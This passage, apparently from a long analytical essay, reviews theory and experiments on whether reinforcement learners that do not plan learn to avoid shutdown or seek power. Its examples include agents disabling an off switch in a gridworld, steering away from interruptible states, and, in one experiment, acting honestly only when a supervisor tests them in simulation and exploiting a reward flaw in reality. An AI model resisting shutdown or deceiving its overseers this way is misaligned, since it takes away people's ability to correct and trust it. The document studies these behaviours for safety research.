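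For the delivery robot, pushing the trolley and then delivering the parcel is worth γ, and driving straight on is worth 0.5. Training therefore produces a robot that covers the switch if γ is above 0.5, and one that drives past if γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0, each entry in the table records only the reward that follows immediately, so pushing the trolley earns nothing. None of these robots looks ahead, and whether one covers the switch depends on whether its training carried credit back far enough.

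Training can credit early actions for a much later reward only if the agent receives that reward. DQN passes rewards back to earlier actions, but it had nothing to pass back in Montezuma's Revenge because it received no rewards there.

Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the situations in which their results are not concerning, and add that it is less useful in practice. That seems right. A robot rewarded only for its immediate movements will deliver parcels only if someone has worked out which movements lead to a delivery, so the foresight comes from the designer. Similarly, a designer who knows about the ladder can reward "down" and the player will survive, but not because of instrumental convergence.

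### Situations outside the training data

So far the theorem compares many training runs with different rewards. Someone who has a trained system will want to know what it will do in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to answer this by permuting the goals the system might have learned instead of the rewards its designers might have chosen.

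They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's action in every state it visited during training was optimal, meaning that it had the highest expected reward. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted the data equally well. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

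Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Rewards are never negative, and the shutdown state gives its reward only once. The rewards of these unvisited states had no effect on training, so permuting them still gives a goal that fits the training data. This lets them apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

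Suppose the delivery robot has moved to another building, and at the entrance it can either roll into a dock that switches it off or go to one of nine rooms and stay there. With γ at 0.9, staying in a room with reward r is worth

r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r

compared with a single payment d for the dock. (Both begin one step later, so that discount cancels out.) The dock is the best choice only if d is at least ten times the reward of the best room. Take any goal for which this is true and swap the dock's reward with that of a room. The robot can now collect the large reward over and over by staying in that room, so the dock is no longer best. There are nine such swaps, and they all give different goals. The dock is therefore best for at most one in ten of the goals in any orbit.

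In general, with n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A distant room also counts if its discounted visits add up to more than one. At γ = 0.9, this includes rooms up to 22 steps away, since 10 × 0.9²¹ is about 1.09. At γ = 0.5, it includes only rooms one step away.

Krakovna and Kramar's first simplifying assumption is that the agent learns a goal during training. They define a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, which they treat as equivalent to a reward function. They also assume that the agent acts optimally for this goal, even in a building it has never entered. To do so, it must work out that the dock is final and the rooms aren't. A planner with a good model of docks could do this, but a table can't, because its entries for the new building still have their initial values. The robot's first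 move there therefore depends on how the programmer chose to break ties.

If training instils only responses, part of the prediction still holds, because new settings can resemble those in training. A neural network that learned to push trolleys in front of red wall switches will probably do the same in another building that has both. Engineers would then see the robot avoid shutdown somewhere new, as Krakovna and Kramar predict, though for a different reason. The prediction fails when shutdown looks different, for example when it involves a dock in the floor.

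The majority result doesn't hold when a robot's responses are arbitrary. If each junction in the new building has five exits, one of which leads to a dock, such a robot avoids the dock at the first junction with probability 4/5, which resembles the theorem's n/(n + 1) with n = 4. But after twenty junctions, only about 1% of these robots are still running, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01. Their responses are independent, so each junction carries another 1/5 chance of entering a dock. By contrast, an agent whose goal is best served by a distant room will avoid all twenty docks, because the goal links its choices.

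It can be hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it has learned a goal or a set of responses. "Reach the end of the level" and "move right and jump over obstacles" describe the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well in any level that runs from left to right. A level with its end on the left would distinguish the two descriptions, provided the agent could perceive where the end was.

### Objections to counting

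Thorstad makes three objections to the 2019 theorem about optimal policies, and expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors. He calls the first *premise shifting*. An argument for catastrophe needs to show that artificial agents will try to disempower humanity, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance helps to explain why we couldn't stop agents that were trying to take over, but it doesn't show that they would try.

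This is a good objection to the argument for catastrophe, and it is stronger for reactive systems. The delivery robot covers the switch but has no larger project that a shutdown would interrupt. The objection matters less to the narrower question of whether such systems seek power at all, because avoiding shutdown is already a small instance of power-seeking on the behavioural definition.

Thorstad's next objection involves an environment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within this network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then we could easily remove the threat by telling the agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated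 agent would recognise the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely, which was that shutdown is one state and there are many alternatives.

A reactive system can't see through a trick, so the second reply doesn't apply to it in that form. For such a system, it matters whether the training rewards distinguish between the states in Dreamland. If a robot earns rewards only for parcels, every state in Dreamland gives no reward, and training won't teach the robot to go there however many such states there are. Similarly, in the version of Montezuma's Revenge with four item values, the reward depends only on the items. If those values are positive, a million extra screens showing an empty inventory wouldn't affect the comparison between leaving and staying. Counting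 features of outcomes is therefore more robust than counting states. But someone has to choose the features, and a designer who rewarded each kind of sheep separately would change the result again. Dreamland is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a probability directly from the number of states.

The third objection is the "motivational inertness" of permutations. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, even more permutations of his values would favour crime, but this would hardly make him more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, he argues, an agent need not be lucky to prefer shutdown to harming people, because a superintelligence with a decent but imperfect capacity for moral learning could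 reliably acquire that preference from decent but imperfect training data.

The part about permutations applies fully to reactive systems, but the reassurance about moral learning doesn't, because a table of responses can't reflect on whether blocking a switch would be wrong. Its behaviour depends on the tasks and dangers it met in training, so the relevant variation is among the tasks people actually set, a much smaller range than an orbit. Designers reward robots for deliveries or clean floors and very rarely for being switched off, so this smaller range may favour staying on more strongly than the permutations do. But a designer who notices the trolley trick can penalise it, and counting permutations doesn't account for such penalties.

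*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general reasoning that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known criticism of this reasoning is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). It mainly disputes the argument that training will probably produce schemers (systems that behave well in order to gain power later) because so many goals would motivate scheming.

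One reply to the counting argument is a parody of it. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the rest, and nearly all such functions are useless at addition. Yet such networks do generalise to new problems, whereas the counting argument would predict that they memorise their examples and fail at everything else. Networks that generalise badly are also possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Training has strong biases, so counting the functions it could produce gives only weak evidence about which one it will produce.

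In the discussion that followed, defenders of counting, including Evan Hubinger, replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. A sceptic asked what counting still adds once each possibility is weighted by its simplicity. The reply was that the weighted majority of goals would still differ from the ones people want. Nobody in the exchange could calculate these weightings for a real network, so the corrected argument remains closer to a research proposal than an established result.

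The parody damages Krakovna and Kramar's argument, because they assume that training picks a goal at random from all those compatible with the data, which is very close to assuming that it picks at random from all the functions that get 992 sums right. It does less damage to Turner and Tadepalli's argument. They vary the reward function instead and, for each one, take whatever policies the training process produces, biases included, so their theorem doesn't assume that networks are chosen at random. If the biases are strong enough to override the rewards, the process isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

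Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained networks have goals in the sense that Krakovna and Kramar need. On the view they call goal reductionism, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may describe the resulting pattern as a goal. For this reason they think scheming is very unlikely, and put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But a network made of heuristics is similar to a reactive policy, and "cover the switch before driving past it" could be one of its heuristics. They recommend predicting a system's behaviour from the behaviour in its training data. For a robot trained in the corridor with the trolley, that method predicts that it will cover the switch.

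### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner now criticizes how people use his theorems, including how he used them earlier. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce systems that pursue reward. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Reward determines the size of the adjustment, and the network need not represent reward at all.

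Suppose the delivery robot uses such a method and currently pushes the trolley with probability 0.2. On one run it pushes and earns a reward of 1, ignoring discounting. With a learning rate of 0.5, REINFORCE, the simplest rule of this type, raises the probability of pushing next time to about 0.36. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.55, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.2. The reward is a number used to compute the update and is not kept afterwards, but the robot keeps the stronger tendency to push trolleys.

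Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward and go without the pizza. This definition is about behaviour, like the definition of power-seeking used here, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. The delivery robot isn't a reward optimizer, because its rules would make it push trolleys and deliver parcels whether or not it still received reward.

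Reward only strengthens behaviour, which supports the idea that training can instil power-seeking behaviour in a system that doesn't plan, with no goal behind it. But this also weakens the link between the theorems and real training. Policy-gradient training strengthens whatever the learner happened to do before a reward arrived, which may be far from the optimal behaviour that the 2019 theorem requires. Turner now regards the focus on optimal policies as a mistake, and has written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He thinks the 2022 theorem suffers less from this problem.

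He has also said that the theorems are useful for understanding systems that make decisions by how much they care about the results, such as a system with an internal utility function over the outcomes it can foresee. That would limit their usefulness to planners, or something close. Turner and Tadepalli had already moved towards this view when discussing the real world. They speculated that highly capable trained agents may optimise internally represented goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities.

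The theorem still covers any retargetable process. Turner's judgement is about which parameter is worth permuting. A planner has an internal utility function that could have been different, but for a reactive policy the only parameters to permute are the rewards and the environment used in training.

One could argue that enough training makes any system behave *as if* it were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. The usual reason given is that any other behaviour leaves a system open to exploitation and certain loss, so training would penalise and remove it. Results from decision theory would then apply to reactive systems too. Tarsney, whose own results assume expected-utility maximisation, is sceptical of the argument.

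Even where the shortcut works, it may work for only some of the conclusions. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality biases an agent, even one with randomly selected desires, towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Training can easily give a reactive system the first bias. The delivery robot chooses a certain delivery over a 50% chance of one because runs in which it did so earned more on average. The second bias is harder to instil. Engineers normally rewrite a robot's rules between runs, so the robot never earns more in a run by preventing a rewrite, and training does not reinforce doing so. A planner could predict that new rules next week would reduce its deliveries, but a reactive robot would learn to resist new rules only if people had tried to change its rules during training runs and resisting had led to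 more deliveries.

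## Small experiments on avoiding shutdown without planning

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes a set of small test environments. One contains an off switch and is similar to the imaginary delivery robot's corridor. The researchers trained two agents in it. Both were model-free, with no built-in planning stage. One learned to disable the switch, while the other left it alone. Both had the same rewards, so the difference must come from how they learned.

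### The off-switch gridworld

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. The direct route goes down a narrow corridor and over an interruption tile. When the agent steps on the tile, it has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the tile, but the route past the button is longer.

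Reaching the goal earns 50 points, every step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that gets stuck on the tile goes on losing points and finishes with about −100. If the direct route takes n steps, it is worth on average

0.5 × (50 − n) + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 − n/2

which is well below zero. The route past the button is worth 50 minus its length, and it always reaches the goal. So an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

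Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They therefore gave each agent a second score, hidden from it during training. This score equals the reward in episodes without an interruption, so going to the button only lowers it.

The agents, A2C and Rainbow, were recent designs in 2017 but are tiny by today's standards. A2C is a policy-gradient method, while Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, a form of Q-learning. Each used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps, or at least 10,000 episodes. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable.

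A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow went straight down the corridor and risked being interrupted at the tile. Their plotted scores differed by only 4 points, presumably because pressing the button took extra steps. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a short article for general readers, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) call the agents' failures across the test suite unsurprising because nobody had designed the agents to solve these problems.

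Nobody had designed Rainbow to tolerate interruptions either, but its good behaviour depended on a small change to the code. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the action the agent executed instead of the one the network proposed. These could differ when the tile held the agent in place, because the network might propose "left" while the agent executed "up", into a wall.

### Safe interruptibility

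*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had already explained why this detail matters. It describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot outside and carry it in. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as though they were part of the job, it will stay indoors, even though the person still wants the boxes from outside.

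An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning don't change what it eventually learns. It should end up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. This is a stronger requirement than that the agent can be interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that engineers can make any policy interruptible by adding an override, but that the override may change the policy the agent goes on to learn.

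Orseau and Armstrong treat the override as part of the agent and not as an event in its environment. In state s, the agent executes action a with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the behaviour people impose on it, such as stopping. I(s) is 1 if state s calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a stop signal, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

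The proofs let θ approach 1 gradually, even for an emergency button. If the override always worked, the agent could never find out what would have happened without it, and it might never learn the task. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so after a million steps about 7% of stop signals would still have no effect.

Given enough exploration of this kind, Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, isn't. Both keep a table of expected rewards, but they differ in what they add to the reward just received when they update an entry:

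- Q-learning adds the *best* entry for the next state.
- Sarsa adds the entry for the action that the agent *actually takes* in the next state.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and the delivery robot doesn't discount later rewards. Pushing the trolley in front of the switch reduces the reward by 2 and guarantees the delivery. If the robot drives up to the uncovered switch instead, there is a 50% chance that a passer-by makes it stop, which ends the run with no reward. The table records the action the robot executes, so it records an interrupted run as "stop".

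Beside the switch, the entry for "drive on" settles at 10, because every run in which the robot really did drive on ended in a delivery. The entry for "stop" settles at 0. The two methods then value the approach to the switch differently. Q-learning takes the better of the two entries, which is 10. It compares this with 10 − 2 = 8 for the trolley, so the robot goes straight. In Sarsa's data, half the approaches lead to "drive on" and half to "stop", so the approach is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is less than 8, and the robot pushes the trolley. (This leaves out the occasional random moves that both methods make in order to explore.)

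The Q-learning robot averages 5 per run on its own rewards when it could get 8, and more training won't change this.

The delivery robot in the original example also used Q-learning, yet it learned to cover the switch. Its table recorded "drive on" even when someone switched it off on the way. With the present numbers, the entry for "drive on" would then average successful and interrupted runs, giving 5, which is less than the 8 for covering the switch. The change to Rainbow's code made the same difference. Logging the wrong action can therefore make a robot cover a switch it would otherwise leave alone, even if the rewards and the learning rule stay the same.

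An agent can also avoid interruptions without touching an off switch, by staying away from states where people can interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa can learn to do this, using an environment in which the agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe state or 1 per step by moving to a state where people can interrupt it. With γ at 0.5, the safe state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the interruptible state would be worth 2 if nobody interfered. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the interruptible state is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to avoid it. A simple fix is to update the table after an interruption with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one that people forced on it.

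Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised planner can be safely interruptible. Their planner learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the planner itself. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would lower its expected reward. The planner evaluates its plans as if nothing will override them, so it doesn't resist. Planning therefore isn't enough to make an agent resist interruption, at least when the interruption is a temporary override built into the agent. The proof is less reassuring about a person pulling out the power cable, since that is an event in the environment and a good planner would predict it.

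### Four training objectives

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend this analysis to other learning methods and other kinds of interference. They supplement the Markov decision process with a rule that gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who examines a neural network before letting it act. It can also represent a worn motor that sometimes fails to do what the policy specifies.

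Several standard ways of defining a good policy agree in an ordinary Markov decision process, but no longer agree once something modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives, with an algorithm for each. The last column shows how they apply to the delivery robot, again assuming that the log records executed actions.

| Objective | Algorithm | How it treats later actions | Straight on or trolley |
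|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Scores whole runs, overrides included | 5 or 8: trolley |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Assumes the best action, without overrides | 10 or 8: straight on |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Assumes the agent's own policy, without overrides | 10 or 8: straight on |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Uses the actions actually executed | 5 or 8: trolley |

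Virtual Sarsa is essentially the repaired version of Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary one. Unlike the other three, evolution strategies try many slightly different policies, measure the total reward of each, and move towards the ones that did best.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can get around interference. It can steer towards states with less interference, for example by disabling a switch or hiding from a supervisor. Or the policy can take a form that doesn't trigger the interference, such as a network that looks harmless on inspection. Reward maximisation encourages both, and the empirical policy value encourages only the first. The remaining objectives encourage neither, because the policies that satisfy them are exactly those that would be optimal without any interference. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values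 of such policies if they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only when its objective has a solution, which is not always the case.

Langlois and Everitt then tested all four algorithms in the off-switch gridworld, with one small change to its layout. They trained each algorithm at least ten times, for at least 10 million steps per run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Each algorithm's final policy was the same across runs, although some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between policies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

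This replication is better evidence about planning than the original experiment. A2C's network might have learned to look ahead, though that is unlikely for so small a network. Langlois and Everitt instead used tables with a row for each combination of the agent's position and the button's state. The table learned by evolution strategies held only a number for each action in each state, and higher numbers made the action more likely. It contained no expected rewards, and nothing in it predicted or compared consequences. The agent still went to the button, so planning is not necessary for learning to avoid shutdown.

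These results show that we can better predict which agents disable the switch by checking whether the training objective counts the effects of future interruptions than by checking whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy it is currently following, while an off-policy method can learn about a different one. A2C and Sarsa are on-policy, and Q-learning and the tested version of Rainbow are off-policy. Leike and colleagues took this to be the relevant difference, but it doesn't predict the behavior of Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy and leaves the switch alone.

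This account is incomplete because none of the four objectives describes policy-gradient methods such as A2C. Langlois and Everitt tried one of these methods, REINFORCE, on a separate problem with three actions, where it behaved unlike all the other methods. They left the explanation to future work. A2C probably learned to press the button because it strengthens actions that preceded high reward in real episodes, and episodes with the button ended better. But nobody has derived this result from theory, whereas the theorems explain Q-learning's result.

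#### The price of ignoring interference

An agent that takes no account of overrides has a corresponding weakness. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky is on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but then makes the agent move at random most of the time. In Langlois and Everitt's version, a random move replaces the chosen one 90% of the time and usually leads away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. So each algorithm behaved well in one of the two environments and badly in the other.

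A robot that learns nothing from people's overrides will, for the same reason, learn nothing from damage to its own motors. Engineers could get both cases right by recording damage as an event in the environment and human overrides as modified actions, but they can't tell in advance which is which for every kind of interference.

In a third experiment, the agent first chooses between doing a task in reality and in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

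| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules. For evolution strategies, the average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. An agent that chose reality and was honest everywhere would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table, although evolution strategies needed far more training.

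Langlois and Everitt call the last policy a kind of "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile. They also write that the agent does badly in the simulation "intentionally", which overstates the case. The policy is a table with rows for the opening choice, the simulation and reality, and no part of it represents the supervisor. Evolution strategies arrived at "honest in the simulation, exploit in reality" because policies closer to that combination scored higher. The policy would still deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, despite its terrible score, because its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

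### Thousands of encounters with the same switch

All these agents learned about interruptions by being interrupted. A2C and Rainbow each had at least 10,000 episodes in the same warehouse, with the button always in the same place. The agents in the later study had 10 million steps, with at most 100 per episode, so they went through at least 100,000 episodes. The button was also close enough to find through random moves, and the benefit of using it came within the same episode.

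The experiments therefore can't show whether a system without planning would disable an unfamiliar switch. Results from the other gridworlds give little reason to expect that agents like these would. When Leike and colleagues moved a lake of lava after training, A2C and Rainbow sometimes ran straight into it. The agents would have learned nothing from a switch that people used only once, after training.

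More recent work has tried to remove the resistance through the reward rather than the learning rule. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement learning agents to collect coins in gridworlds with buttons that postpone shutdown. Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures. *Neutrality* is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length of episode. *Usefulness* compares the coins that it collects in an episode of a given length with the most it could have expected to collect in that time:

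expected coins in episodes of length l ÷ highest possible expected coins in length l

The usefulness of a policy is the average of this ratio over the episode lengths it produces. Suppose an agent could collect two coins in a short episode and four in a long one. An agent trained only to collect coins would press the button every time. By the new measures, four coins in a long episode are no better than two in a short one, because each is the most the agent could have collected in that episode.

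The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. But with two possible episode lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still postpones shutdown half the time. Neutrality removes the advantage of a longer episode, but it doesn't make an agent leave the button alone, which was the aim of the original test.

### Short-sighted learners and outer loops

Another way to stop a learner from disabling its switch is to make it ignore the future, as the delivery robot does when γ is 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learner stays short-sighted when engineers add a second layer of training.

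Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't acquire that behaviour more often than by chance, however long it trained. In these terms, the off switch gives every agent an incentive to disable it, but Q-learning with correctly logged actions hides the incentive. Krueger and colleagues themselves studied incentives for a learner to change its own future inputs. For example, a news service can predict its readers' clicks better by learning what they like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

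One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the reward at the present step and subtracts 1 at the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, so the agent cannot plan. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by REINFORCE with γ set to 0, and they learned to defect, as one would expect when training ignores the next step.

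Then they added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains 10, 100 or 1,000 agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. It also varies the agents' learning rates. It ranks agents only by their reward at the last step of each interval. By that step, an agent that consistently cooperates is earning 0 and one that consistently defects is earning −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperator. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the inner learning rule still gave no weight to future rewards and the rewards had not changed.

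A supervised learning test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly 0 in the next round and so easier to predict. Raising the second prediction to 0.5 adds 0.25 to its expected squared error, so the shift reduces total error if the first number's variance is larger than 0.25. Learners trained in the ordinary way stayed near 0, while many trained with an outer loop and a large population moved above 0.5.

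Cooperating with one's next move isn't power-seeking, because it doesn't widen the range of goals that the agent could achieve. But like pushing the trolley, it means giving something up now for a benefit later. Suppose engineers train a thousand short-sighted delivery robots and regularly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. Robots that happen to push the trolley will deliver twice as often as the others. Each robot's own learning works against the habit, but frequent enough copying can spread it.

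An outer loop isn't always needed. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with γ at 0 and no population, and 10 of 30 runs ended with an agent that mostly cooperated. An agent that usually repeats its last move cooperates mainly after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects mainly after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. Its table can therefore give cooperating as high a value as defecting. But the agent learned to cooperate only when Krueger and colleagues started it with an invented memory of a bad experience of defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The outer-loop results didn't depend on a special starting point like this.

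They tried to hide the incentives again by rotating the agents through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever agent comes next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy it. In most cases, cooperation fell back to nearly its level without an outer loop, but with ten agents and selection after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

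The rotation failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and they came back more often if they liked it. Some change in the readership was therefore guaranteed, so the experiment tested whether the outer loop would increase it. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy; below that, the outer loop produced less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think rotation is unsuitable here because the copies of the readership diverge, so a learner that moves between them keeps meeting readers for whom its predictions are wrong.

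## Hoarding and power in agents trained on games

Unlike the off-switch gridworld, which had one useful button, richer games have many things worth acquiring, such as money, tools and influence over other characters, and no single action that a researcher has set up as the power-seeking one. These games also bear on Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues gave no extended argument for it.

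An agent that gathers resources in a game may have a general tendency to seek power, or it may have learned a tactic that works in that game. A transfer test, which puts a trained agent in a situation it never met in training, can help to tell which. Gathering an unfamiliar resource that has become useful is much better evidence of a general tendency than continuing to gather a familiar one that has become useless, which shows a habit.

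### Text adventures scored for power

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues turned 134 text-based games into MACHIAVELLI, a test of AI conduct. The player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Together the games have more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for power, harm to other characters' well-being, and thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained agents on ten of the games and compared them with other players.

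The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and measures it by physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being, and social influence. A playthrough's score is the sum of these four measures over every scene. Mujtaba and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a player who picks actions at random gets 100. The score measures accumulated influence, which isn't quite the same as the range of goals the player could still achieve.

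The main agent uses a form of Q-learning, with neural networks that encode the text of the scene and of each available action. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps on one game, with only the game's points as reward.

| Player | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Q-learning agent | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
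| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |
| Q-learning agent, penalised in training | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Q-learning agent, half steered | 15.6% | 96 | 100 |
| Q-learning agent, fully steered | 11.9% | 88 | 95 |

The language model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which earned hardly more points than the random player. Because it played so poorly, its low score for power is weak evidence about language models in general.

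The last two rows come from steering a finished agent away from one type of conduct at a time, such as killing or gaining money, and averaging the results. A classifier judges which actions involve that conduct, and the agent then picks an action with probability

(1 − α) × the agent's own probability + α × the classifier's probability

At α = 0.5 the two count equally. At α = 1 the agent's training no longer affects its choices, so its points fall to the random player's level.

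For the agent penalised in training, a separate model flagged harmful or power-seeking actions, and the training procedure subtracted a penalty from their estimated values. This agent lost only 2 percentage points of game score, but its excess power over the random player fell from 64 to 6. So an agent could earn nearly as many points with about a tenth of the extra power. Perhaps the first ways of scoring that a learner finds tend to involve fights and money, while gentler ways earn almost as many points.

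The high scores could also simply reflect longer playthroughs. Power is summed over scenes, so a player who survives longer accumulates more of it, and more of everything else. The Q-learning agent's scores for power, ethical violations and harm to others' well-being all rose by similar proportions, to 164, 162 and 177, as they would if it had played for longer. The penalised agent makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation, because it presumably had to get about as far to earn nearly as many points. Dividing each total by the number of scenes would show whether longer play explains the scores.

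The games' writers also influenced what counts as a way to gain power. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents towards or away from one kind of conduct, power tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, and to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They suggest that scenes often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one.

None of this tests for a general tendency to seek power, since each agent played only the game it was trained on. One test could move an agent to an unfamiliar game, which is feasible because the agent reads scenes and actions as text. Another could keep the same game but shuffle the points among its achievements, training a new agent for each shuffle, much as Turner and Tadepalli permute rewards. If most of these agents still scored well above 100 for power, power would be useful for many goals in that world. If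 most scored about 100, the original result would instead reflect where the game's writers happened to put the points.

### Locked ramps in hide-and-seek

Carlsmith cites hide-and-seek agents as discovering the usefulness of resources. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes these agents. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can grab and move objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Locking a ramp therefore takes it away from the other team while the agent's own team can still use it.

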